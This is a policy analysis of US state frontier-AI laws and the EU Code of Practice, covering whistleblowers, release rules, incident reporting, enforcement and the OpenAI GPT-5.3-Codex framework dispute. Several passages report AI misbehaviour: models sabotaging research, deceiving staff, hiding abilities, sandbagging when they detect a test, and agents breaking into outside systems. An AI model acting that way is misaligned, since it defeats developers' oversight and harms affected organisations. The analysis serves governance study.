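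When the newspaper asked Wiener about this in November 2025, he correctly answered, "I think it would be before or after."

Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group that had supported an early draft, told the newspaper that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. That overstates the burden, since reasonable cause is enough, but the worry is fair. An employee who sees a danger that breaks no rule has to judge whether it is large enough to count as a catastrophic risk. Someone who expects 30 deaths, below the threshold of 50, has no protection under this part of the law. Neither does someone who expects a human hacker to use the model for an enormous cyberattack, which falls outside the definition. I expect cautious employees to say nothing in such cases, or to look for a violation to report instead.

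Wiener defended the law as "a very bold new step" because it protects reports about practices that may be legal. This protection is new for most California employees, though the Public Press notes that the state's health care workers already had it. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, argued that if too many people could claim protection, more of them would use it unfairly, and that companies had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. The trade secrets argument would be stronger if SB 53 protected leaks to the press. The law instead protects reports to officials and managers, exempts employees' reports from the public records law, and directs the attorney general to weigh trade secrets before passing a report on. A contractor's report to the attorney general would put a company's secrets at no more risk than an employee's report would.

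### Employees outside the safety team

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees in every industry who report a suspected violation of law to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. SB 53 expressly preserves this protection. It also makes a large frontier developer's published framework legally binding, so breaking the framework violates state law, and section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports it, including an accountant or a recruiter. This may be SB 53's most useful protection, and it did not require a new whistleblower provision. The Institute for Law & AI finds that the same favourable burden of proof and access to court orders apply.

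These employees can also report to Cal OES, since it is a government agency, but they are not protected if they report a danger that breaks no law. They may also be unable to use the anonymous channel, because SB 53 only requires companies to open it to covered employees. Luskin adds that California courts already let people sue over a firing that violates public policy, which could help employees whom SB 53 leaves out.

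### New York

Assemblymember Bores originally wanted AI laboratories to "not fire employees that flag risks", according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The March 2025 draft, published by the New York State Senate, would have protected employees, corporate officers, and the contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical harm. They could have told the company or the attorney general about an unreasonable or substantial risk even if the company was obeying the law. The penalty for retaliation, up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, would have gone to the employee.

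The whole section on employee protections was already gone when the legislature passed the bill in June, so Governor Hochul's negotiators didn't remove it. The final text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no such protections and leaves rights under other laws intact.

New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, is broader than California's. It has covered independent contractors as well as employees since 2022, according to JD Supra. It also protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths. Workers normally have to raise the matter with their employer before going to a public body. Hogan Lovells' *New York dramatically expands whistleblower protection law with sweeping amendments* lists exceptions, including when a worker reasonably believes that a supervisor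 would destroy evidence, or already knows and won't act. Workers have two years to sue.

New York protects more people than SB 53 from retaliation, and for a wider range of warnings. Unlike SB 53, though, it doesn't require an anonymous channel, monthly updates or reports to directors. Its rule that people go to their employer first is also awkward when the employer is hiding something.

### Illinois

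Illinois copied California's chapter almost word for word. SB 53 already contains the monthly updates and the quarterly reports to officers and directors, and it gives covered employees a hotline. Davis Wright Tremaine nonetheless presents the updates, the reports, and access to the Illinois attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline as going beyond California.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) lets covered employees report to the state's emergency management agency, whereas California left out the equivalent channel to Cal OES. It also amends the state's Whistleblower Act to bar employers from retaliating against *any* employee who in good faith discloses, or threatens to disclose, a violation of the new law. The clause doesn't specify a recipient, so read literally it would protect an employee who went to a newspaper, though a court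 might read in the limits that apply to the Whistleblower Act's general protections.

Those general protections cover any employee who reports a substantial and specific danger to a government agency or a supervisor, again with no minimum number of deaths. Foley & Lardner's *Illinois Broadens Scope of Whistleblower Act* explains that amendments in force since January 2025 exclude independent contractors. But the Illinois General Assembly's definition counts a worker as an employee unless the worker is free from the company's control, does work that is outside its usual business or away from its premises, and has an independently established trade. Someone hired as a contractor to test models in the developer's office, under its direction, would very likely count as an employee.

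Illinois's act is weaker on enforcement than California's. It leaves out California's provisions on the burden of proof, court orders and attorney's fees, so an employee must rely on the Whistleblower Act's remedies, and its list of violations that carry civil penalties doesn't include retaliation or failure to set up the channel. The act also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts from the public records law any employee report "made under Section 30", but the whistleblower rules are in section 20, and section 30 has nothing to do with reports. Unless another exemption applies, a company might be able to request an employee's report about it.

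### Three people learn of the same broken promise

Suppose that in 2028, when all three laws are fully in force, a large frontier developer skips an outside test that it promised in its framework. A safety researcher, a salesperson and a contractor find out. The contractor works from home for several AI companies and is genuinely independent. Each column assumes that the person works in that state.

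| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | May use the anonymous channel or hotline, or go to a manager, the attorney general or a federal authority | May tell the company, then a public body such as the attorney general | Same as California, and may also go to the emergency management agency |
| Salesperson | May tell a manager or any government agency under the general law; access to the anonymous channel is uncertain | Same as the researcher | May disclose the violation in good faith under the Whistleblower Act; access to the anonymous channel is uncertain |
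| Contractor | No protection under SB 53 or section 1102.5 | Same as the researcher | Probably no protection |

If the framework had never promised the test, skipping it would have broken no rule. Suppose instead that the three learn the model gives expert-level help with a nerve agent and the company plans to release it anyway, as its framework allows. In California, only the researcher could safely report this. In New York all three could, and in Illinois the researcher and the salesperson could.

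In Illinois, the duty to follow a framework starts only in 2028, so an employee who reports in 2027 that a developer didn't follow its framework would have to argue that the lapse creates a danger or violates some other rule.

### Use of the channels and the federal bill

In January 2027, California's attorney general must begin publishing yearly reports on what covered employees have disclosed, which will give the first official figures on the state's channels. The reports will be anonymised and aggregated, and will count only disclosures that the attorney general has reviewed. They won't include complaints that stay inside a company's anonymous channel or, it seems, disclosures from employees outside the covered group. The New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until January 2027.

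Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, proposed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Luskin describes it as a bipartisan bill that would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a possible AI security vulnerability or violation in good faith, with no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage. It would also void the arbitration agreements that SB 53 permits. The bill would change the most for the independent contractor in California, who has the least protection of anyone in the example.

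## The EU Code of Practice compared with the state laws

The developers covered by the state laws also offer their models in the European Union, where they must obey the EU AI Act. Most of the Act deals with particular uses of AI, but one part regulates "providers", the companies that put general-purpose AI models on the European market. Their duties began on 2 August 2025.

Every provider has to document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have four more duties, which CSIS lists:

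- evaluate the model, using their own staff or outsiders
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model with adequate cybersecurity

Broadly, a systemic risk arises from the abilities of the most advanced models and could do widespread harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. A model falls into the systemic-risk tier if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, can also designate a model that took fewer.

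Lawmakers left the details of how to carry out the Act's four duties to a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, and its Safety and Security chapter is for the systemic-risk tier. That chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the four duties into ten commitments. Four cover the identification, analysis, acceptance and reduction of risk, one covers cybersecurity and one covers incidents. The other four, on the safety framework, the report on each model, staff responsibilities and record-keeping, let the AI Office check the rest.

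### Who signed the Code

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act binds every provider. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than by other routes. The Code states, however, that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission's *General FAQ* states that a company that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance through other means. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

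The five developers that SB 53 almost certainly covers made three different choices:

- OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code.
- xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must prove in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.
- Meta declined to sign.

The Commission's list has 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. Three leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, are not on it. Providers without a systemic-risk model don't have to sign the safety chapter, so the smaller companies on the list may have no commitments under that chapter.

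Meta still has all four duties under the Act, but it must persuade the AI Office that its own methods are good enough. Meta has more freedom, because the Act is vaguer than the Code, but less certainty about what the AI Office will accept.

### From the framework to the decision to release

A signatory must first write a safety framework, as a large frontier developer must under SB 53. The European framework must also estimate, for each risk the company divides into levels, when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest level any of its models has reached. The company must finish the framework at least two weeks before releasing a model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. It must review the framework at least once a year and record in the review any failures to follow it, with the reasons.

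Next the company identifies the risks of the particular model. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what many people, or a few powerful ones, believe or do. It must also look for other systemic risks, for example to privacy, critical infrastructure or democratic processes. For each risk it identifies, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could occur.

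The company then sets its acceptance criteria, the rules for deciding whether a risk is tolerable. For the four mandatory risks, these must include measurable capability levels, at least one of which the model has not yet reached. For example, a model at one level might save a trained chemist time, and a model at the next might let a novice make a nerve agent. The company must justify why the risk at each level would be acceptable with the planned safeguards, and add a safety margin in case its tests understate the model's abilities or its safeguards fail.

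The company chooses these levels itself, much as it chooses its thresholds under SB 53, but the Code requires levels that can be measured, not just described in words.

In the evaluation stage, testers must try as hard as a realistic attacker would to draw out the model's dangerous abilities, and must guard against the model deliberately doing badly because it detects a test. They should normally get a version with as few safeguards as possible, since a model may be able to answer questions it refuses. Samwald and colleagues consider 20 business days enough for most evaluations. The company then estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, and keeps monitoring the model after release.

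As part of that monitoring, the company must give independent researchers free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one the company has already shown to be safe. The company may not take legal action against researchers who follow basic rules, such as not disrupting the service or misusing people's data. Newsom's working group recommended such a safe harbor, but SB 53 doesn't include one.

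A signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

### The model report

The company explains its decision in a Model Report, which the AI Office must receive by the time the model goes on the market. The report has to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would fail. It also has to include:

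- all the evaluation results that help explain the risks, with a description of how the testers got them
- at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can form its own view
- an estimate of the risk with and without safeguards
- the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months

A transparency report under SB 53 needs only summaries of the risk assessments and their results. The random samples that the EU Code requires are the most important addition, because they prevent a company from choosing only the tests that make its model look safe.

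The AI Office does not have to approve the report before release. The AI Office may let a company acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the company immediately sends a shorter one with the main justification. The company must update the report when something undermines its reasoning. For its most capable models, it must also send a new version at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or the company will release a better model in less than a month.

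### Outside evaluators and whistleblowers

With two exceptions, the Code requires independent outsiders to evaluate the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the company's own staff. The outsiders can't depend on the company financially, and the company must give them enough time, information and access.

The first exception covers a model that is similarly safe to an earlier one, or safer. The company must expect the model to have no materially new way of causing harm. The model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant tests, apart from small increases that don't matter for the risk, and the company must know of no other difference that makes it more dangerous. New flagships will seldom meet these conditions, because developers release them to outperform earlier models. The exception is more useful for smaller, cheaper models.

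The second exception applies if the company can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, for instance a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is easier to abuse, because a company could offer terms that few evaluators would accept. But the company would have to explain its search to the regulator, which can ask how many evaluators it contacted.

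CSIS reports that companies fought this requirement, arguing that it goes beyond the Act, which lets providers do their own evaluations. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the Code's working groups, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The companies were right about the text of the Act, so Meta has a good argument for relying on its own tests.

California and New York only require developers to describe how they use outsiders. According to Cooley, the audit in the Illinois law checks whether a developer substantially complies with the law and has sound internal controls. The European evaluators test the model itself, but a company could pass the Illinois audit without any outsider testing its model for dangerous abilities.

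The Code asks less of companies on whistleblowing. Signatories commit to a "healthy risk culture", and the Code's examples of what would indicate one include telling workers every year about the company's whistleblower policy and not retaliating against people who report systemic risks to the authorities on reasonable grounds. Neither example is compulsory, because a company could point to other evidence of a healthy culture. The EU's general whistleblower directive, which CSIS describes as already quite strict, provides firmer protection. But the Code's wording covers anyone who learned of the risk through work for the company, which would include the contractors whom SB 53 leaves out.

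### Five differences from the state laws

| | EU Code of Practice | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 operations, or designation by the AI Office | 10^26 operations |
| Risks | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, large-scale manipulation, and other systemic risks such as those to fundamental rights | Weapons, cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and loss of control, above a minimum scale of harm |
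| Must the developer find the risk acceptable before release? | Yes | No |
| Main reader of the documents | The AI Office | The public |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |

**Compute.** The European threshold of 10^25 operations covers about six times as many models as the American threshold of 10^26. In May 2026, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 in Epoch AI's data and about 15 between the two thresholds. GPT-5 is between them if Epoch's estimate is right. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is just below the European threshold, but the AI Office could still designate it, a power no state official has.

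The EU also has no revenue test for its heavier duties. A start-up that trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations would have to submit a Model Report to the AI Office, although the Code lets small and medium-sized companies give less detail.

**Risks.** The most visible European addition is manipulation. Developers must test whether their models could shift the beliefs of a large population, for example before an election, and no state law covers this. Companies must also consider risks to fundamental rights, but these are not among the four risks they must always assess.

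Unlike the state laws, the Code covers models that make large cyberattacks much easier for human hackers, which is probably the more common danger. The Code also sets no minimum number of deaths, so a company can't dismiss a systemic risk because it expects 30 deaths instead of 51.

**The decision to release.** Suppose Company B from the SB 53 example, which has $2 billion in revenue, finds that its new model gives expert-level help with a nerve agent. SB 53 lets it release the model if its framework permits. If it has signed the Code, it must determine that the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin, before it releases the model in Europe, and then defend that conclusion to the AI Office.

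The European rule is milder than SB 1047's release ban because the developer applies its own criteria. Under SB 1047, a court could have found the remaining risk unreasonable even if the developer disagreed. The European rule is also part of a voluntary code. Meta, which did not sign it, must still assess and reduce systemic risks under the EU AI Act, but it has not made the code's commitment to hold a model back.

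Under the EU Code, the AI Office receives the framework in full and the Model Report with only the redactions that national security laws require. The public gets summarised versions of both, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. SB 53 lets anyone read a large frontier developer's framework, but it gives the attorney general no right to see the redacted parts.

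Outsiders can notice when a company weakens a promise in the framework it publishes under California's law, but they can't see the evidence behind it. The EU's AI Office can see the evidence, but the public has to trust the office to act. The two approaches complement each other when a company is subject to both, since a European researcher can read the framework published under California's law.

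**Deadlines.** A signatory's deadline depends on what its model contributed to:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights
- 10 days for a person's death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations

The time to report starts when the company learns of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. The European deadlines for infrastructure and cybersecurity incidents are much shorter than California's 15 days, although CSIS's conclusion that companies have longer to report in Europe than under most of the American bills is true of deaths. The Code also covers more events. If thieves copy a model's weights and hurt nobody, the company has to tell the AI Office within five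 days but does not have to tell California or New York.

After the first report, the Code also requires the company to send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report analysing the root cause within 60 days of the resolution. SB 53 does not require follow-up reports.

### Fines and enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office could not enforce the rules on models until 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for Company B would be about $60 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

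Providers have longer, until 2 August 2027, to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The EU's simplification package of 2025–26, known as the AI Omnibus, kept the original date for the rules on general-purpose models. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the package postponed the rules for certain high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products to August 2028. The postponed rules concern uses of AI, such as a business applying a system to a sensitive task.

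The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, described the requests to Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Companies must answer by law, and one that ignores a request can receive a second request and then a fine.

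Virkkunen did not name the developers in August. In October, the press reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, links the requests to summer incidents in which the two companies' AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems. The AI Office had found the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient. These requests cover the same topics as the August ones, so they may well be the same letters. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents at all.

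The reporting duty has already proved unclear in practice. In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a later security incident known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv, in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, notes that the Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. The Code sets reporting deadlines but does not define a "serious" breach. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI's earlier Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

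The AI Office has much stronger powers than any state office but few staff to use them. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that its evaluation unit has 36 staff. The office's publicly known enforcement against model developers has so far consisted of questions, and it has not announced any fines or model withdrawals.

### Whether the states copied Europe

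Opponents of state AI laws can present them as European regulation brought to America. A respectable academic version of this idea is the "Brussels effect", the law professor Anu Bradford's term for the way EU rules spread abroad. Companies that need the European market follow EU rules everywhere, and other governments then adopt similar ones. SB 53 seems to fit this pattern, since the AI Act became law a year earlier, in 2024, and both laws require companies to assess severe risks and report incidents.

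CSIS rejects this explanation. It finds that the American and European rules developed together between 2023 and 2025, among the same experts, companies and campaign groups. Bengio campaigned for SB 1047 and began work on the Code shortly after the veto. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was a vice-chair of the Code's transparency working group and co-wrote the report of Newsom's working group. Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI lobbied on nearly all the proposals. CSIS adds that European negotiators used the compute threshold in President Biden's 2023 order as a benchmark.

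The overlap of people alone can't settle whether the state laws drew on European ideas, because the same experts could have carried those ideas to California. CSIS also has a reason to prefer its conclusion. It wants Washington to base a federal law on the state laws, and the Trump administration would be easier to persuade if they were not European imports.

The dates support CSIS more strongly. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, almost a year before the Commission published the Code. The bill already had counterparts to most of the Code's main commitments, when European law had only its four broad duties. SB 53 gained its transparency rules on 9 July 2025, the day before the final Code came out. Wiener's staff could have read earlier drafts of the Code, so the timing doesn't rule out some borrowing.

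The content of the state laws is further evidence that the states didn't copy the EU. California, New York and Illinois left out the most distinctive parts of the European approach, which are its lower compute threshold, its inclusion of manipulation as a risk, its requirement that developers decide whether risks are acceptable, and full disclosure to a regulator. SB 1047 went further than European lawmakers wanted to go. Experts told CSIS that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found it too burdensome, and EU negotiators never considered a mandatory shutdown capability, which the bill would have required.

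The companies' earlier promises are a more likely common source. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers agreed to publish safety frameworks and to withhold models whose risks they could not reduce to an acceptable level. The Code turned both promises into commitments that a regulator can check, while SB 53 made only the first a legal duty. According to CSIS, University of Oxford researchers compared several companies' frameworks with the Code in 2025 and found substantial agreement. Meta also published a framework despite refusing to sign the Code, so the practice doesn't depend on the Code.

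Europe may still have more influence on the next round of rules. California's Department of Technology has to consider international standards when it recommends changes to SB 53's thresholds, and a developer that already writes Model Reports for the AI Office would need little extra work to produce similar reports for a state. So far, though, the clearest case of one government's law shaping another's is within the United States, where New York and Illinois took much of their text from California.

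## The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint and the duty to follow a published framework

SB 53's duty to publish and follow a safety framework took effect on 1 January 2026. By 10 February, a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework with a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The accusation was the first public allegation of a breach of the law and depended on one line in a table.

### What the developers published

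Anthropic was the first major developer to set out how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework, published on 19 December 2025, covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI models and loss of control. Anthropic kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document that may go beyond the law or differ from it.

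At the start of 2026, OpenAI's framework was its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), last updated five months before Newsom signed SB 53. Google had a Frontier Safety Framework, xAI had a Risk Management Framework, and Meta had a Frontier AI Framework. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes Google's and xAI's. All four began as voluntary policies.

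The closest thing to an independent grading of the companies' safety frameworks is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025), which gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ and xAI and Meta a D+. The institute used four indicators of its own, not the ten topics in SB 53, so the grades don't show whether any company complied with the law. The July 2026 edition found that the newer frameworks had "weak teeth", partly because some lacked genuinely independent audits.

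### The complaint

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" cybersecurity capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks, including by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful software vulnerabilities. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" in a post quoted by Fortune (2026).

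The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that a model at this level needed safeguards against misalignment and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for example by deceiving staff, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy. The framework defines this as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions without human direction, enough to cause a harm such as a cyberattack. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability.

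Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, answered that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

### What the framework promised

The Preparedness Framework contains a table of the risks and safeguards for each capability level. For "large-scale internal deployment" of models with High cybersecurity capability, the table calls for safeguards "against misalignment" that meet OpenAI's High standard, described in Appendix C.2.

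The line concerns OpenAI's own use of the model, so the public launch did not trigger it. OpenAI was using the model internally, and its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a large system for monitoring its staff's use of Codex models. That suggests large-scale deployment, although the framework does not define the term.

The Midas Project reads the line to mean that a High rating is enough. The line has no condition about autonomy, whereas the neighbouring line on misuse applies only "for external deployment", so OpenAI evidently wrote conditions into this column when it wanted them.

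The framework's risk column supports OpenAI. According to that column, models able to bypass OpenAI's technical safeguards could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, compromise the company's ability to track and reduce all other risks. If each safeguard is meant to address the risk listed beside it, a model without long-range autonomy doesn't need this one.

Another table in the framework has a row on long-range autonomy that calls for a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model has High capability in any tracked category. Read literally, this supports the Midas Project, and it would also have covered earlier models that OpenAI treated as High for biology. But the row lists a "potential response" to long-range autonomy, so OpenAI can argue that it applies only to models with that capability.

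The Midas Project's reading is more natural, since a company that wants a condition on a safeguard would normally put it next to the safeguard. But OpenAI's reading is defensible, and the text is less clear than Calvin's comment suggests.

### Whether the model met the condition

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that the model was. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. In one, which simulates attacks on a computer network, it solved 12 of 15 scenarios (80%), compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex.

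OpenAI could argue that a precautionary rating does not trigger the duty, but this would be a weak defence because OpenAI put its High safeguards against misuse in place on the basis of the same rating. A duty that applied only once a company was certain of the rating would also give companies a reason to avoid finding out. However, applying the duty to precautionary ratings makes it more burdensome for a company to give one.

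If OpenAI's reading is right, the case depends on autonomy. The company's evidence was proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, the committee that oversees the framework. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust evaluations for long-range autonomy.

The system card contains evidence on both sides:

- OpenAI wrote that the model's steady progress through multi-step attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
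- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, saw the model produce new findings after tens of hours of work.
- Irregular, a security company, found that the model solved none of the challenges in its test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to the two capabilities. It rated the model High for cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but it treated the lack of firm evidence of autonomy as a reason to assume the model lacked it. The definitions also overlap, since a model that can automate a whole attack on a well-defended target can carry out a long sequence of actions without much human direction. OpenAI could reply that the model may qualify as High only because it finds and exploits vulnerabilities, which takes less autonomy.

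### Whether OpenAI followed the framework

Suppose the Midas Project's reading is right and the line applied. OpenAI would still not have needed any particular safeguard. Appendix C.2 lets it deal with each plausible route to severe harm by establishing one or more of five claims:

- the model cannot carry out the harmful task autonomously
- it reliably applies human values
- it reliably follows instructions
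- human and AI oversight would detect and stop harm
- the system around the model denies it the access it would need

OpenAI could therefore have accepted that the line applied and argued that the model's lack of autonomy satisfied it. But it would have had to document that claim in a Safeguards Report, with evidence and remaining risks, for the Safety Advisory Group to assess. The framework suggests autonomy evaluations as evidence, and OpenAI lacked robust ones. Oversight would not have made up for this, because OpenAI's monitoring checked the model's actions only afterwards, which the company wrote would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal use.

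An outside test in the system card makes a defence based on the model's inability even harder. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, gave GPT-5.3-Codex 0.88 out of 1 for its ability to sabotage AI research, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo noted that such gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely mainly on what a model can't do. However, the tasks were short, and the testers had told the model to commit sabotage. Apollo also found low rates of covert deception, so its results show greater ability but little sign of intent.

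The dispute is therefore mostly about what OpenAI had to establish. Under the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI had to show that the model was safe to use widely inside the company, while under OpenAI's reading, it only had to conclude that the model probably lacked autonomy.

OpenAI published its interpretation in the system card on the day of the release and promised to make it explicit in a later version of the framework. The Midas Project argued that if the rules were unclear, the company should have clarified them beforehand. Under SB 53, OpenAI could have added the autonomy condition on 4 February and published the new text with a justification within 30 days, which would have removed most of the basis for the complaint.

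SB 53 gives no rule for resolving ambiguity in a framework, so a court would have to choose one. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, which would favour the state, but they also tend to interpret penalty laws narrowly, which would favour OpenAI. SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith could protect OpenAI's public claim to have complied, but it does not cover the duty to comply.

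Another question is whether SB 53 made the Preparedness Framework binding. The act defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risk, so an older voluntary policy can qualify. The Preparedness Framework fits this definition imperfectly because it addresses much larger disasters than the act does, those causing thousands of deaths or serious injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the reply Nolan reports, OpenAI disputed the meaning of the clause but did not argue that the framework lacked legal force.

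### Enforcement

The Midas Project could not take OpenAI to court, because only the attorney general can seek SB 53's civil penalties. Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. The complaint fits that prediction, except that The Midas Project mainly had to compare two documents OpenAI had published. It had no access to OpenAI's internal Safeguards Report on cyber misuse, which the system card only summarizes.

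In February the attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI transparency and safety laws. It would not comment on any investigation, including whether one existed. In November 2026 the attorney general filed a suit, which the next section covers along with the Hugging Face incident.

The possible penalty in the Codex case is hard to estimate because the act does not define what counts as a single violation, a gap that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out. If the whole episode were one violation, the maximum would be $1 million. The act does not require a daily count, but if a court counted each day from the release to 28 May, when OpenAI published a new framework, there would be 112 violations and a maximum of $112 million.

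### Why vague promises are safer

The new document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, is its declared framework under SB 53. It also serves as the public summary of the framework that OpenAI must give the EU's AI Office. The Preparedness Framework remains in use, and OpenAI (2026) says it includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. The new framework does not require safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use.

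| | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Cybersecurity level that GPT-5.3-Codex may have reached | High | Tier 2, defined in nearly the same words |
| Safeguards for internal use at that level | Safeguards against misalignment if use is large-scale | "Appropriate safety mitigations" |
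| What a critic would have to show | The safeguards were missing | The mitigations were not appropriate, or the remaining risk was not acceptable |

A complaint like the Midas Project's would be much harder to bring under the new text. OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable, and an outsider would need the company's internal assessment to dispute its judgment. The new framework does not undo a breach in February, if there was one.

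OpenAI's two texts illustrate why SB 53 gives companies a reason to be vague. A company that commits to a particular safeguard can break the law by omitting it, while a competitor that promises "appropriate" measures can legally omit the same safeguard. Anthropic and OpenAI now both keep their more ambitious policies separate from the document they publish to comply with the law.

OpenAI had other reasons for the change, so it doesn't prove that the complaint made the company more cautious about what it promised. OpenAI needed a text that matched the law's smaller definition of catastrophe, and the AI Office was due to gain its enforcement powers in August. The penalty is also modest, at no more than $1 million per violation. Avoiding a lawsuit, or a public finding that it broke a safety law, probably matters more to the company.

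Defenders of SB 53 can reply that the law limits how vague a framework can be. A framework must address all ten topics in the statute, and the attorney general can seek a penalty for one that does not. The new OpenAI framework shows that the list has some effect. It describes three tiers of capability each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, although OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. But the list does much less to make companies describe their safeguards in specific terms.

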